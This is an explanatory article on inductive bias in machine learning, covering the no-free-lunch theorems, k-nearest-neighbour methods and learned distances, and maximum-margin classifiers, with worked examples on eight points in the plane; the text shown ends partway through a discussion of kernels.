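# Inductive bias in machine learning: how nearest neighbours, maximum margin, minimum description length and cross-validation decide about unseen inputs

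## What an inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

An inductive bias is what a machine-learning algorithm assumes, beyond its data, to answer questions that the data leave open. Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or wanted mail, then has to sort new messages that nobody has marked. The old messages don't logically determine how to classify a new one, so the filter must also rely on assumptions.

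The standard setting is classification. Each possible input, or instance, has features (the size of a block, the words in a message) and a label. The learner receives training data, a finite list of instances with their labels, and returns a hypothesis, a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. If the answer is a number, such as a price, the rule assigns a number instead of a label. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can return. A hypothesis is consistent if it gets all the training labels right. An unseen instance is any input that is not in the training data, even if it closely resembles one that is.

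Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with blocks on a table. The training data are a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner biased towards describing blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that uses only shape will conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit the training data, but they give opposite predictions for a small blue sphere. Choosing the correct rule requires knowledge from outside the two examples, such as experience of handling balls.

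The usual definition of inductive bias comes from Tom Mitchell's 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. As Gordon and desJardins quote it, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Preferring colour and preferring shape are both biases in this sense, though only one of them suits blocks.

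### Two other meanings of the word

Statistical bias is a kind of error, the gap between the truth and a learner's prediction averaged over many possible training sets. An inductive bias is an assumption, and if it is correct, even a strong one can leave the learner with no statistical bias. The appendix to *How to Shift Bias* shows this with a toy model in which the learner guesses a single binary value. The learner relies on a built-in answer with strength s, between 0 and 1, and has a small error rate p when it uses the data alone. The size of its statistical bias is (1 − s)p if the built-in answer is right and (1 − s)p + s if it is wrong. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.5, these are 0.05 and 0.55. At full strength the learner ignores its data and makes the same guess for every training set, so its statistical bias is 0 if the built-in answer is right and 1 if it is wrong.

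In newspapers, "bias" mostly means unfairness. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) distinguishes this sense, the unjust effect of automated decisions on particular people, from inductive bias and from human cognitive biases. Unfairness can enter a system through its data, its algorithm or the way people use it, so an inductive bias may contribute to it. But even a learner without prejudice needs an inductive bias, so no working learner is unbiased in Mitchell's sense.

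### What a learner without a bias can do

Mitchell supposes that a learner has no bias, so it keeps every hypothesis consistent with the training data and treats them all alike. For each of these hypotheses that labels an unseen instance positive, another labels that instance negative and agrees with the first everywhere else. The second hypothesis also fits the training data, so the learner keeps both. The hypotheses therefore split evenly on every unseen instance, and the learner can only look up the labels it has stored.

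Suppose each instance has five binary features, so that it is a string such as 11010. There are 2^5 = 32 such strings. A concept is a choice of which strings are positive, so there are 2^32 concepts, a little under 4.3 billion. Now suppose the learner may only use rules that, for each feature, require a 1, require a 0 or accept either ("don't care", written \*). There are 3^5 = 243 such rules, so this restriction excludes all but about one in 18 million concepts before the learner sees any data.

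The restriction also lets the learner classify strings it has not seen. Suppose the training examples 11010 and 11001 are positive and 01010 is negative. A rule that covers both positives must leave the last two features open, and to exclude the negative it must require a 1 in first place. Four of the 243 rules do this: 110\*\*, 11\*\*\*, 1\*0\*\* and 1\*\*\*\*. All four label the unseen strings 11000 and 11011 positive and the fifteen unseen strings that begin with 0 negative, so they agree on 17 of the 29 unseen strings. They disagree on the remaining twelve, which all begin with 1. Without the restriction, 2^29 concepts fit the same three examples, and exactly half of them label any given unseen string positive.

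The 17 answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the true concept is among the 243 rules the learner considers. Suppose the true concept is "the first two features agree". It fits all three examples and makes 00000 positive, but all four surviving rules classify 00000 as negative. The concept is not among the 243 because no pattern of required values can express agreement between two features. The learner would be wrong about 00000, and nothing in its data would reveal the error. With more examples, it might find that no rule in its class fits, which would at least be a warning.

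### Restriction and preference

The limit to 243 rules is a restriction bias, which excludes some hypotheses altogether. A preference bias ranks the hypotheses the learner could return without excluding any, so that one wins over another when both fit. The usual example is a decision tree, a chain of questions about features that ends in a label. ArtInt, Poole and Mackworth's online textbook, points out that a decision tree can represent any function of binary features, and that the learning algorithm prefers small trees to large ones. A third influence, search bias, comes from the order in which the algorithm searches the hypotheses. A program that builds its tree from the top down, one question at a time, may never reach the smallest tree that fits.

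A learner with only those 243 rules can never learn "the first two features agree", however much data it receives. A tree learner might start with the single question "is the first feature 1?", which fits the three examples above. If 00000 then arrives with a positive label, the learner has to grow a larger tree, and it can grow one that compares the first two features. For this reason Montana State University's course notes *Decision Tree Learning* recommend preference over restriction as a general policy, while noting that some systems have both.

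Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) goes further, treating restriction as unnecessary and arguably undesirable. An older textbook would fit a curve with a low-order polynomial. The alternative is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that depends on the order of its term, so the curve can still bend if fitting the data requires it. Something similar seems to hold for language models, the neural networks that learn to produce text. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their inductive bias depends less on the hard limits on what they can represent than on the soft constraints within those limits.

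For an unseen instance, a preference matters as much as a restriction. When two hypotheses both fit the data, the ranking alone decides between them, and the lower-ranked one has no effect on the prediction, just as if it had been excluded. Gordon and desJardins grade restrictions by strength (a strong one leaves a small hypothesis class) and by correctness (a correct one leaves the true concept in it). A preference can also be badly wrong, but unlike with a restriction, more data can overrule it.

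### No free lunch, by counting

Mitchell's tie is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a counting proof of the simplest version for any finite number of inputs and labels. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data fix the labels of m inputs. The true function could assign any labels to the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions are consistent with the data. Choosing a label for one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the consistent functions give that input the chosen label. This is exactly 1/k of the consistent functions, whichever input and label are chosen and whatever the training labels are.

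Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, show the same thing with an example about oatmeal. A bowl of oatmeal has three binary features, its temperature, colour and smell, so there are eight kinds, from 000 to 111. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2^8 = 256 possible ways to label them. The learner has tried every kind except 110 and 111 and disliked them all, which leaves four of the 256 possibilities. Suppose the learner guesses N for 110 and T for 111.

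| Truth about 110 and 111 | Learner's guess | Share of unseen kinds it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | N, T | 1/2 |
| N, T | N, T | 0 |
| T, N | N, T | 1 |
| T, T | N, T | 1/2 |

The average error is 1/2. Any other guess gives the same four errors in a different order, so its average is also 1/2. This holds for a learner that guesses N, N because it expects more bad bowls after six bad ones, and for a learner that expects a good bowl next because the last six were bad.

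The table would look the same whatever the training labels were, so the average error over all 256 possibilities is also 1/2. The labels may also be uncertain, so that a given kind of oatmeal is tasty only some of the time. The theorem then averages evenly over all the probabilities of tastiness that each kind might have, and the expected error on unseen kinds is still 1/2.

### Wolpert's reading and a reply to it

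David Wolpert proved the first of these theorems. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), he concluded that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which the first has the lower error on unseen instances as targets on which the second does, so all algorithms are equivalent on average. This applies even to cross-validation, the common practice of choosing whichever algorithm does best on held-out examples, which is on average no better than choosing whichever does worst.

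In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats the even average over all problems as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world, so he does not claim that all algorithms do equally well in practice. He takes the theorems to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. The formula for expected performance multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. One list depends only on the algorithm, and the other only on how probable each target is. Anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is therefore making an assumption, stated or not, about how probable each target is.

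Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the words "on average". Counting the four rows of the oatmeal table equally gives each a probability of 1/4, which is itself an assumption. It is a peculiar one because it makes the label of every untried bowl a fair coin flip, whatever the tried bowls were like. All learners then perform equally well on average because there is nothing to learn from the tried bowls about the untried ones.

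Wolpert anticipated this objection. He argued that even if the real world is not uniform, its non-uniformity could just as easily favour the rival algorithm, and that the algorithms come out equal again when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this applies the uniform average to distributions of problems instead of to the problems themselves, still without justifying it. They also think many critics have conceded too much. The standard answer, which also appears in ArtInt's *7.6 Limitations*, is that learning is possible because not all functions are equally likely. In their view, critics who give this answer take on the burden of showing how the world in general is arranged, when those who proposed the uniform average should have defended it first.

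They seem to be right about where the burden lies. The count still holds, though, and a weaker conclusion follows from it without any averaging. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In the table, for example, if 110 is tasty and 111 is not, a learner that guesses N, T is wrong both times, and one that guesses T, N is right both times. No learner of this kind is best everywhere, so each has a bias that suits it to only some situations.

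The more constructive half of the reply concerns what an algorithm is. The theorems treat a learner as a function from data to a hypothesis. Many standard methods also take a second input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model, such as a hypothesis class or a set of prior probabilities. The simplest example is empirical risk minimisation, which takes the data and a hypothesis class F and returns the rule in F that makes the fewest errors on the data. A rule's risk is the probability that it mislabels a new example. With n training examples, the expected risk of the returned rule exceeds the risk of the best rule in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n), where |F| is the number of rules in F.

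With 20 examples, that bound is about 0.37 for the 243 rules on five-feature strings, which is weak but better than nothing. For all 2^32 concepts it is about 0.74, which is useless because a coin flip is wrong only half the time. With 1,000 examples, the bound for the 243 rules falls to about 0.05. The method that returns the rule with the most training errors has a matching guarantee that its rule will be close to the worst in F. So relative to a given class, there is a good reason to prefer the rule with the fewest training errors to the rule with the most.

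One theorem makes the two methods equal and the other ranks them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that both can be true because being "close to the best rule in the class" can be of little use. When every label is a coin flip and there are far more possible inputs than examples, the best and worst rules in any moderately sized class are both wrong about half the time. The guarantee still holds in that case, but a rule that meets it predicts little better than guessing.

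A guarantee of this kind does not determine which class to choose, and neither does the size of a class. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18, like hours on a clock. The task is to predict f(0) from f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Nearly everyone says 0, from the rule f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the three observations equally well and gives 9. The first rule belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 19² = 361 members. The second belongs to the class of all rules x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. The second class was contrived for the example, but a bound that depends only on |F| and n treats the two classes alike, and if the cubic is the true function, choosing the straight lines gives the wrong answer.

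The reply to Wolpert therefore moves the need for justification from the method to the model, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald openly say. A user who has grounds for choosing a particular model class has grounds for trusting the result. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point about methods that work through a series of ever larger classes, whose guarantees also depend on a restrictive choice made beforehand. It is harder to say where the grounds for that choice could come from, and Ebtekar and colleagues extend the counting argument to show that past successes alone cannot supply them. With deep neural networks, it is less clear what the user needs grounds for, because the boundary between method and model is disputed.

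### Unseen inputs and unfamiliar ones

The bound on empirical risk minimisation also assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that one unchanging probability distribution produces all the examples, both training and new, and produces each independently of the others. The assumption lets us treat a learner's errors on the training data as a sample of its future errors, much as a pollster treats a thousand voters as a sample of the electorate. It concerns the source of the examples rather than the form of the true rule, so it can fail even when the hypothesis class is well chosen.

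Nearly every new input is absent from the training data. If the features are continuous measurements with a probability density, such as exact weights or lengths, the chance of meeting the same instance twice is zero. Yes-or-no features behave in much the same way once there are enough of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result for m binary features whose combinations are all equally probable. With n training examples, leaving out the inputs already in the training data changes the expected risk by at most n/2^m. For 40 features and a million examples, that is less than one in a million. The guarantees of learning theory apply to unseen inputs as long as the source of the data stays the same.

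An unfamiliar input is an unseen instance of a kind that the source of the training data rarely or never produces. If a kitchen serves cold, dull, reeking oatmeal once in a thousand mornings, a learner could be wrong about that kind every time and add only 0.001 to its risk. The i.i.d. guarantee allows this because it concerns the average over what the kitchen serves. If the same learner is then used in another kitchen, which serves that kind every day, the guarantee no longer applies. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs met in use. The learner will still label each bowl, since a hypothesis assigns a label to every possible input, but the label will depend almost entirely on the bias.

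### Eight points in the plane

The effect of a bias is easier to see in a data set small enough to work through by hand. Here each instance is a point in the plane, given by two numerical features, and its label is negative or positive.

| Points | Label |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) | negative |
| (2, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2), (3, 1) | positive |
| P = (1.4, 1), Q = (4, −3), R = (−30, 40) | unknown |

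P, Q and R are all unseen. P lies among the training points and Q a little way outside them. R is 50 units from the origin, while every training point is within about 3.2 units of the origin, so R is probably unlike anything the source of the training points would produce, although eight points cannot prove that. With two possible labels each, P, Q and R can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways. For each of these, there is a rule over the whole plane that gives those labels and also gets all eight training points right, so the training data do not determine the labels of P, Q and R.

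## Nearest neighbours: nearby inputs share a label

The eight training points don't determine the labels of P, Q and R. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest training point. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the early eleventh-century *Book of Optics*, where Alhazen used it to explain how people recognise objects by sight. The mathematics came much later, in two unpublished reports by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and 1952 and a paper by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart in 1967.

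### The rule and its assumption

The general version consults k neighbours, where k is a whole number that the user picks.

1. Choose a metric, which is a formula for the distance between two instances. The usual one is straight-line (Euclidean) distance.
2. Store the training data.
3. When a new instance arrives, compute its distance to every stored instance.
4. Take the k closest. If two are equally far away, take the one that comes earlier in the data.
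5. Return the label that most of the k have. If the answer is a number instead of a label, return the average of their values.

This is the k-NN rule, or 1-NN when k = 1. With two labels, an odd k avoids tied votes. Step 2 only stores the data, so the bias must come from the metric, k, and the decision to predict from neighbours' labels.

Two instances with identical features can have different labels, as when two patients have the same test results and only one of them is ill. So let η(x) be the probability that an instance with features x is positive. The k-NN rule assumes that η changes slowly over distance in the chosen metric. In the standard form of this assumption there is a constant L such that, for any two instances x and x′,

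|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′).

If L is 0.1, two instances one unit apart can differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of being positive. The condition is defined only once a metric is chosen, because the metric sets the distance between instances.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, argue that this form requires the wrong kind of smoothness. With n training points, the k nearest neighbours of x fill a ball around x that holds roughly k/n of the probability. How much η varies inside that ball matters, whatever the ball's radius. η can therefore change quickly where data are dense and the ball is small, but it has to stay steady over a long distance where data are sparse and the ball is wide. Even then, η can vary freely as long as it stays on one side of 1/2, since the majority label remains the same.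 This variation causes problems only near the decision boundary, where η crosses 1/2.

### P, Q and R

The table shows the results of 1-NN on the three open points, first in the original units and then after dividing the second feature of every point by ten. It lists training points by their original coordinates in both cases.

| Units | Point | Nearest negative | Nearest positive | 1-NN label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
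| original | P | (1, 0), at 1.08 | (2, 1), at 0.60 | positive |
| original | Q | (1, −1), at 3.61 | (3, 0), at 3.16 | positive |
| original | R | (0, 1), at 49.20 | (2, 2), at 49.68 | negative |
| second feature ÷ 10 | P | (1, 0), at 0.41 | (2, 1), at 0.60 | negative |
| second feature ÷ 10 | Q | (1, −1), at 3.01 | (3, 0), at 1.04 | positive |
| second feature ÷ 10 | R | (0, 1), at 30.25 | (2, 2), at 32.22 | negative |

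In the original units, R gets its label because one training point, at a distance of almost 50, is about 1% closer than another. A distance that large could indicate that R is an unfamiliar input, but the rule only compares distances with one another, so it returns "negative" just as it would if R were very close to that training point.

If the second feature is a length, recording it in centimetres instead of millimetres divides it by ten. The predicted label for P then becomes negative, although the objects being measured haven't changed. P differs from (2, 1) only in the first feature, by 0.6, and from (1, 0) mainly in the second, by 1. Shrinking the second feature therefore leaves P's distance from (2, 1) unchanged and removes most of its distance from (1, 0). Any divisor above √5, or about 2.24, changes the label.

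So the choice of units is part of the bias. The training data give no reason to prefer either set of units here, because in both, each of the eight points has the same label as its nearest neighbour. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which makes the answer independent of the units (P comes out positive). But this assumes instead that a typical difference in one feature matters as much as a typical difference in any other, even if one feature is a patient's temperature and the other is a column of random digits.

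### Cover and Hart's limit

Let r be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve, even one that used η. The best rule predicts the more likely label at each x and is wrong with probability q(x), the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), so r is the average of q over all instances. Cover and Hart proved that, with two classes, the expected error of 1-NN tends to a limit of at most 2r(1 − r) as the training data grow. If r is 5%, the limit is at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

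The lecture notes *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) give a short version of the argument. If a training point has probability p of falling within a small distance d of x, all n points miss that neighbourhood with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows for any p above zero. So the nearest neighbour converges to x, and if η is continuous there, the neighbour's chance of being positive approaches η(x). The true label at x and the neighbour's label then behave like two independent tosses of the same biased coin. The 1-NN rule errs when the tosses differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η), or equivalently 2q(1 − q).

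The average of 2q(1 − q) over x equals 2r(1 − r) minus twice the variance of q, so it can't exceed 2r(1 − r). The two are equal when every instance is equally uncertain. Suppose instead that the labels of 90% of instances are certain and the other 10% are coin flips. Then r is still 5%, but 1-NN also tends to 5%, because no rule does better than 1-NN on a coin flip.

*Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* (2024) points out that 1-NN fits every training label exactly, including noisy ones, and still generalises, which should have made the later discovery of similar behaviour in deep networks less surprising.

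The original proof required the instances to have a probability density, with both the density and η continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave a short proof that the bound holds without these conditions, for every distribution over finitely many numerical features, and credited an earlier result of Stone's that already implied it. Training and new examples must still be i.i.d., so the theorem doesn't help with a point like R if the source never produces examples near it. The theorem also gives only a limit, not the number of examples needed to get close to it.

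### How many neighbours

The extra error of 1-NN comes from relying on a single noisy label. Suppose each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the input. A close neighbour's label is then wrong 5% of the time, while a majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens about 0.7% of the time. With unlimited data, using three neighbours instead of one cuts the total error from 9.5% to about 5.7%, close to the unavoidable 5%. For larger k, Devroye's *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* proves a bound that holds for all distributions. The limiting error exceeds the unavoidable error r by at most 73% of r for k = 5, 20% for k = 11 and 4% for k = 101.

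With finite data, a larger k also brings in neighbours from further away, where η may differ. When k = n, every training point votes on every input, so the vote is the same for every input. For the eight points in their original units, k = 3, 5 and 7 give P, Q and R the same labels as k = 1, but at k = 8 the vote is tied four to four everywhere in the plane.

Training error can't be used to choose k, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour and k = 1 therefore gives zero error. In practice, people choose the k with the lowest error on held-out examples. In theory, k should grow without limit as n grows, but slowly enough that k/n shrinks to zero. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta recount that under these two conditions the error of k-NN tends to r itself, for any distribution over finitely many numerical features.

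k-NN's convergence in the limit is compatible with the no-free-lunch count because it doesn't bound how much data the rule needs. For any given n, one can colour the plane like a chessboard with squares much smaller than the typical gap between training points. A point's neighbours then give almost no information about its label, and k-NN is close to guessing. With vastly more data it would learn the chessboard too, so its bias is a preference and not a restriction. How soon k-NN does well depends on the smoothness assumption, and in many dimensions it can need a very large amount of data.

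### What the assumption costs in many dimensions

When there are many features, a point's nearest neighbours can be far away. Suppose the training instances are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, one for each feature. A smaller cube around the centre that holds 1% of them has a volume of 0.01, so its edge is 0.01^(1/d). In two dimensions the edge is 0.1, so these instances are close together. In ten dimensions it is 0.63, a figure that *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* takes from a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. The central point's neighbours now span well over half the range of every feature, and some are closer to the surface of the larger cube than to its centre. In 100 dimensions the edge is 0.955.

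The consequences for accuracy are easiest to calculate in regression, where the answer is a number and k-NN averages the neighbours' values. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, assumes that the true function obeys the same kind of smoothness condition as η above. The error then has two parts:

- Averaging k noisy values leaves a squared error proportional to 1/k.
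- The k neighbours lie within a distance of roughly (k/n)^(1/d). Over that distance the function can drift by a proportional amount, which adds a squared error of up to about (k/n)^(2/d).

A larger k reduces the noise and increases the drift. The two are equal when k is about n^(2/(2+d)), and the squared error is then proportional to n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving this error requires 2^(1+d/2) times as much data.

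| Dimensions d | Edge of a cube holding 1% of the data | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 0.63 | 64 times as much |
| 100 | 0.955 | about 2 × 10^15 times as much |

Kpotufe proves that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor across every function that meets the smoothness condition. The slow rate therefore comes from the assumption, which is too weak to help much in many dimensions, and only a further assumption can improve it. If the slope of the function also changes gradually, for example, the rate can improve to n^(−4/(4+d)), as taught in Pleiss (2025), *Lecture 11*. In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes about 11 times the data instead of 64 times. Classification can also be easier than regression, because the learner only has to find the more likely label. Chen and Shah therefore describe its difficulty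 in terms of how often instances fall near the decision boundary.

Pleiss reports that k-NN correctly classifies 97.3% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set, although these calculations suggest it should do very badly on images. Each image has 784 features, one per pixel, and there are only 60,000 training examples. The usual explanation is that real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most settings of 784 pixels look like static, and the ones that look like digits vary in relatively few ways, such as slant and stroke thickness.

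Kpotufe makes this idea precise with a local, or intrinsic, dimension. If doubling the radius of a small ball around x multiplies the share of data inside it by about 2^d, then the data have dimension d near x. A crumpled sheet of paper has dimension 2 in this sense, though it sits in three-dimensional space. Kpotufe shows that the d in the error rate is this local dimension, not the number of features, and that k-NN benefits from a low d without being given its value. But the number of features isn't enough to determine whether d is low.

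### Learned distances

Nearest neighbours can fail even in low dimension if the metric puts the wrong inputs close together. Shifting a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left can put it far from the original in pixel distance, although it still shows the same dog. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features and distance "could make prediction impossible". Their solution, now the standard one, is that a program can learn the distance as well.

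The simplest learned metrics extend the rescaling of the eight points. For two instances that differ by u in the first feature and v in the second, the squared distance becomes au² + 2buv + cv². Ordinary distance has a = c = 1 and b = 0, and dividing the second feature by ten changes c to 0.01. A learning algorithm can adjust a, b and c so that each training point is close to a few others with the same label and further from points with a different one. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024) updates an older method of this kind with deep-learning techniques. The resulting method, ModernNCA, often outperforms decision-tree methods and other deep networks on tabular data.

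For images, k-NN usually measures distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, already trained on other data, computes from an image. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Without training the networks further, they stored the embeddings of the labelled training images and classified each test image by a vote among its nearest neighbours. With embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network trained to match pictures with text, 1-NN was right 83.70% of the time and 9-NN 86.61%. EfficientNetV2, a network trained directly on labelled images, scored 85.56%, and EVA-02, the best such network in the comparison, scored 90.05%.

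Volkov and colleagues report each network's accuracy at the k that scored best on the test images, which inflates the results a little. The effect must be small, because 7, 9 and 11 neighbours gave SigLIP 2 scores within 0.3 points of each other. The results with fewer stored images are more telling. With one labelled example per category, 1-NN on SigLIP 2 embeddings still got 46.57% right, where blind guessing would get 0.1%. Ten examples per category raised accuracy to 70.5%. Labels do change slowly over distance in this space, so the reply holds up for ordinary photographs.

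The smoothness came from the network's earlier training, however, and that training now supplies most of the bias. Volkov and colleagues used the same voting rule and labelled images with CLIP, an older network of the same type, and its best score was 80.42%, about six points lower. The gap can be wider on unusual material. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compares two embeddings on 218 kinds of cuneiform sign. With ten neighbours, k-NN got 7.79% right using a network trained on ImageNet photographs and 16.29% using one trained on cuneiform. Both figures are low, and a metric that works for photographs evidently works poorly on cuneiform.

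A network can also learn to treat the wrong images as similar. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten networks that produce embeddings of tissue images. Medical centres stain and scan their slides differently, and a good metric for diagnosis would ignore those differences. For each of 2,000 images from five centres and five types of cancer, they counted how many of the 50 nearest neighbours showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre, then divided the first total by the second. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. The ratio for Phikon-v2 was 0.74, so an image's neighbours came from the same centre more often than they showed the same cancer.

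This affected the predictions. When k-NN predicted the wrong cancer, de Jong and colleagues checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital had no effect, one in five would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. k-NN was still applying its assumption that nearby inputs share a label, but in this space the nearby images were largely those from the same hospital.

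Further training can change which inputs are neighbours. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained several pathology networks to counteract differences in stain and scanner. It scored them on a later version of the index, which *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) sets out. This version leaves out neighbours from the same physical sample. It counts only neighbours with the same disease from another centre and those with another disease from the same centre, and the score is the first group's share of the total, from 0 to 1. Retraining raised every network's score, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and how well neighbours indicated the disease changed comparatively little. But someone first had to decide that stain and scanner should be ignored. The same retraining would remove the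 differences that a laboratory needs to see when it checks whether its staining is consistent.

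## Maximum margin: classes are separated by a wide gap

A maximum-margin classifier draws one boundary for the whole space, whereas a k-NN classifier labels each new point by a separate local comparison. The boundary is a straight line if there are two features, and a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent (a hyperplane) if there are more. Usually many such boundaries fit the training data, and the learner chooses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The best-known learner of this kind is the support vector machine (SVM), which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik described in 1995. Considering only straight boundaries is a restriction bias, and choosing the one with the widest gap is a preference bias.

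### The widest gap between the eight points

The labels are y = +1 and y = −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w = (w₁, w₂) and an intercept b. It gives each point x the score w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The boundary is the line where the score is zero, and a point's distance from it is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂²).

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it is. So we can choose the scale at which the nearest training point has a score of +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest gap belongs to the shortest w. This gives the hard-margin problem:

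minimise ‖w‖, subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point.

For the eight points, two of the constraints determine the answer. The negative point (1, 0) requires w₁ + b ≤ −1, and the positive point (2, 1) requires 2w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2. The shortest vector that satisfies this is w = (1, 1), and b must then be −2. The other six points meet their constraints too, with scores of −1 or −2 for the negatives and 1 or 2 for the positives. The boundary is therefore x₁ + x₂ = 2, with a margin of 1/√2, or about 0.707.

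The coordinates of P add up to 2.4, those of Q to 1 and those of R to 10, so P and R are positive and Q is negative. In the same units, 1-NN labelled Q positive and R negative.

The training points (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0) lie exactly at the edge of the gap and are called support vectors. The other four training points could move anywhere outside the gap on their own side, or be removed, without changing the boundary. The solution w is always a weighted sum of support vectors, with plus signs for the positives and minus signs for the negatives. Here w is (2, 1) − (1, 0).

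### Letting points into the gap

The hard-margin problem has no solution if no line separates the classes, and a single odd point near the gap can swing the boundary a long way. The soft margin allows points to break the constraint at a price. In the form that Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, give, every training point has a slack ξ ≥ 0, and the learner solves

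minimise ‖w‖² + λ × (sum of the slacks), subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ.

A point with a slack between 0 and 1 is inside the gap but on the correct side of the boundary, while a point with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side. The user chooses the penalty λ.

For the eight points, any λ of 2 or more gives the hard-margin boundary. At λ = 1, letting (1, 0) and (2, 1) into the gap with a slack of 0.4 each lowers the objective from 2 to 1.6. The solution is then w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = −1.4. The new boundary is x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.75, and the distance from it to the edge of the gap grows from 0.707 to 1.118. Q is now classified as positive and R as negative, but all eight training points are still on the correct side. Training error is therefore zero at both settings and can't be used to choose between them.

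### Units and kernels

If we divide the second feature by ten, as before, the same two points determine the boundary, but their constraints now give w₁ + 0.1w₂ ≥ 2. The shortest vector that satisfies this is about (1.980, 0.198), with b = −2.980. In the original units, the boundary is x₁ + 0.01x₂ = 1.505.

| Classifier | Boundary in original units | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard margin, original units | x₁ + x₂ = 2 | positive | negative | positive |
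| soft margin with λ = 1, original units | x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.75 | positive | positive | negative |
| hard margin, second feature ÷ 10 | x₁ + 0.01x₂ = 1.505 | negative | positive | negative |

All three hard-margin predictions flip, whereas the same rescaling changed only P for 1-NN. Vertical distances have shrunk, so the gap's width is now almost all horizontal and the boundary is nearly vertical. Much smaller changes of units can also flip predictions. If x₂ is divided by s, where s is at least 1, the boundary in the original units is x₁ + x₂/s² = 1.5 + 0.5/s². R flips once s exceeds about 1.12, Q at about 1.18 and P at √5. All these lines pass through (1.5, 0.5), halfway between (1, 0) and (2, 1), so they differ most for points far from the data. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation happens to give x₁ + x₂ = 2 again.

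A kernel changes the measure of width more radically. Because w is a weighted sum of support vectors, the score of a new point x depends on the data only through dot products between x and the support vectors. Finding the weights also uses only dot products between training points. So we can replace every dot product with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that is itself a dot product in some other feature space. The learner then finds the widest gap in that space without computing the new features. Dividing the second feature by ten is a simple case, with the kernel x₁x₁′ + 0.01x₂x₂′.

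The kernel (x·x′ + 1)² adds the squares and pairwise products of the features as new dimensions. A flat boundary in this larger space can be a curve in the original plane. It can also represent "the first two features agree", which none of the 243 rules on binary strings could express. If the features take the values +1 and −1, the product of the first two is +1 exactly when they agree.

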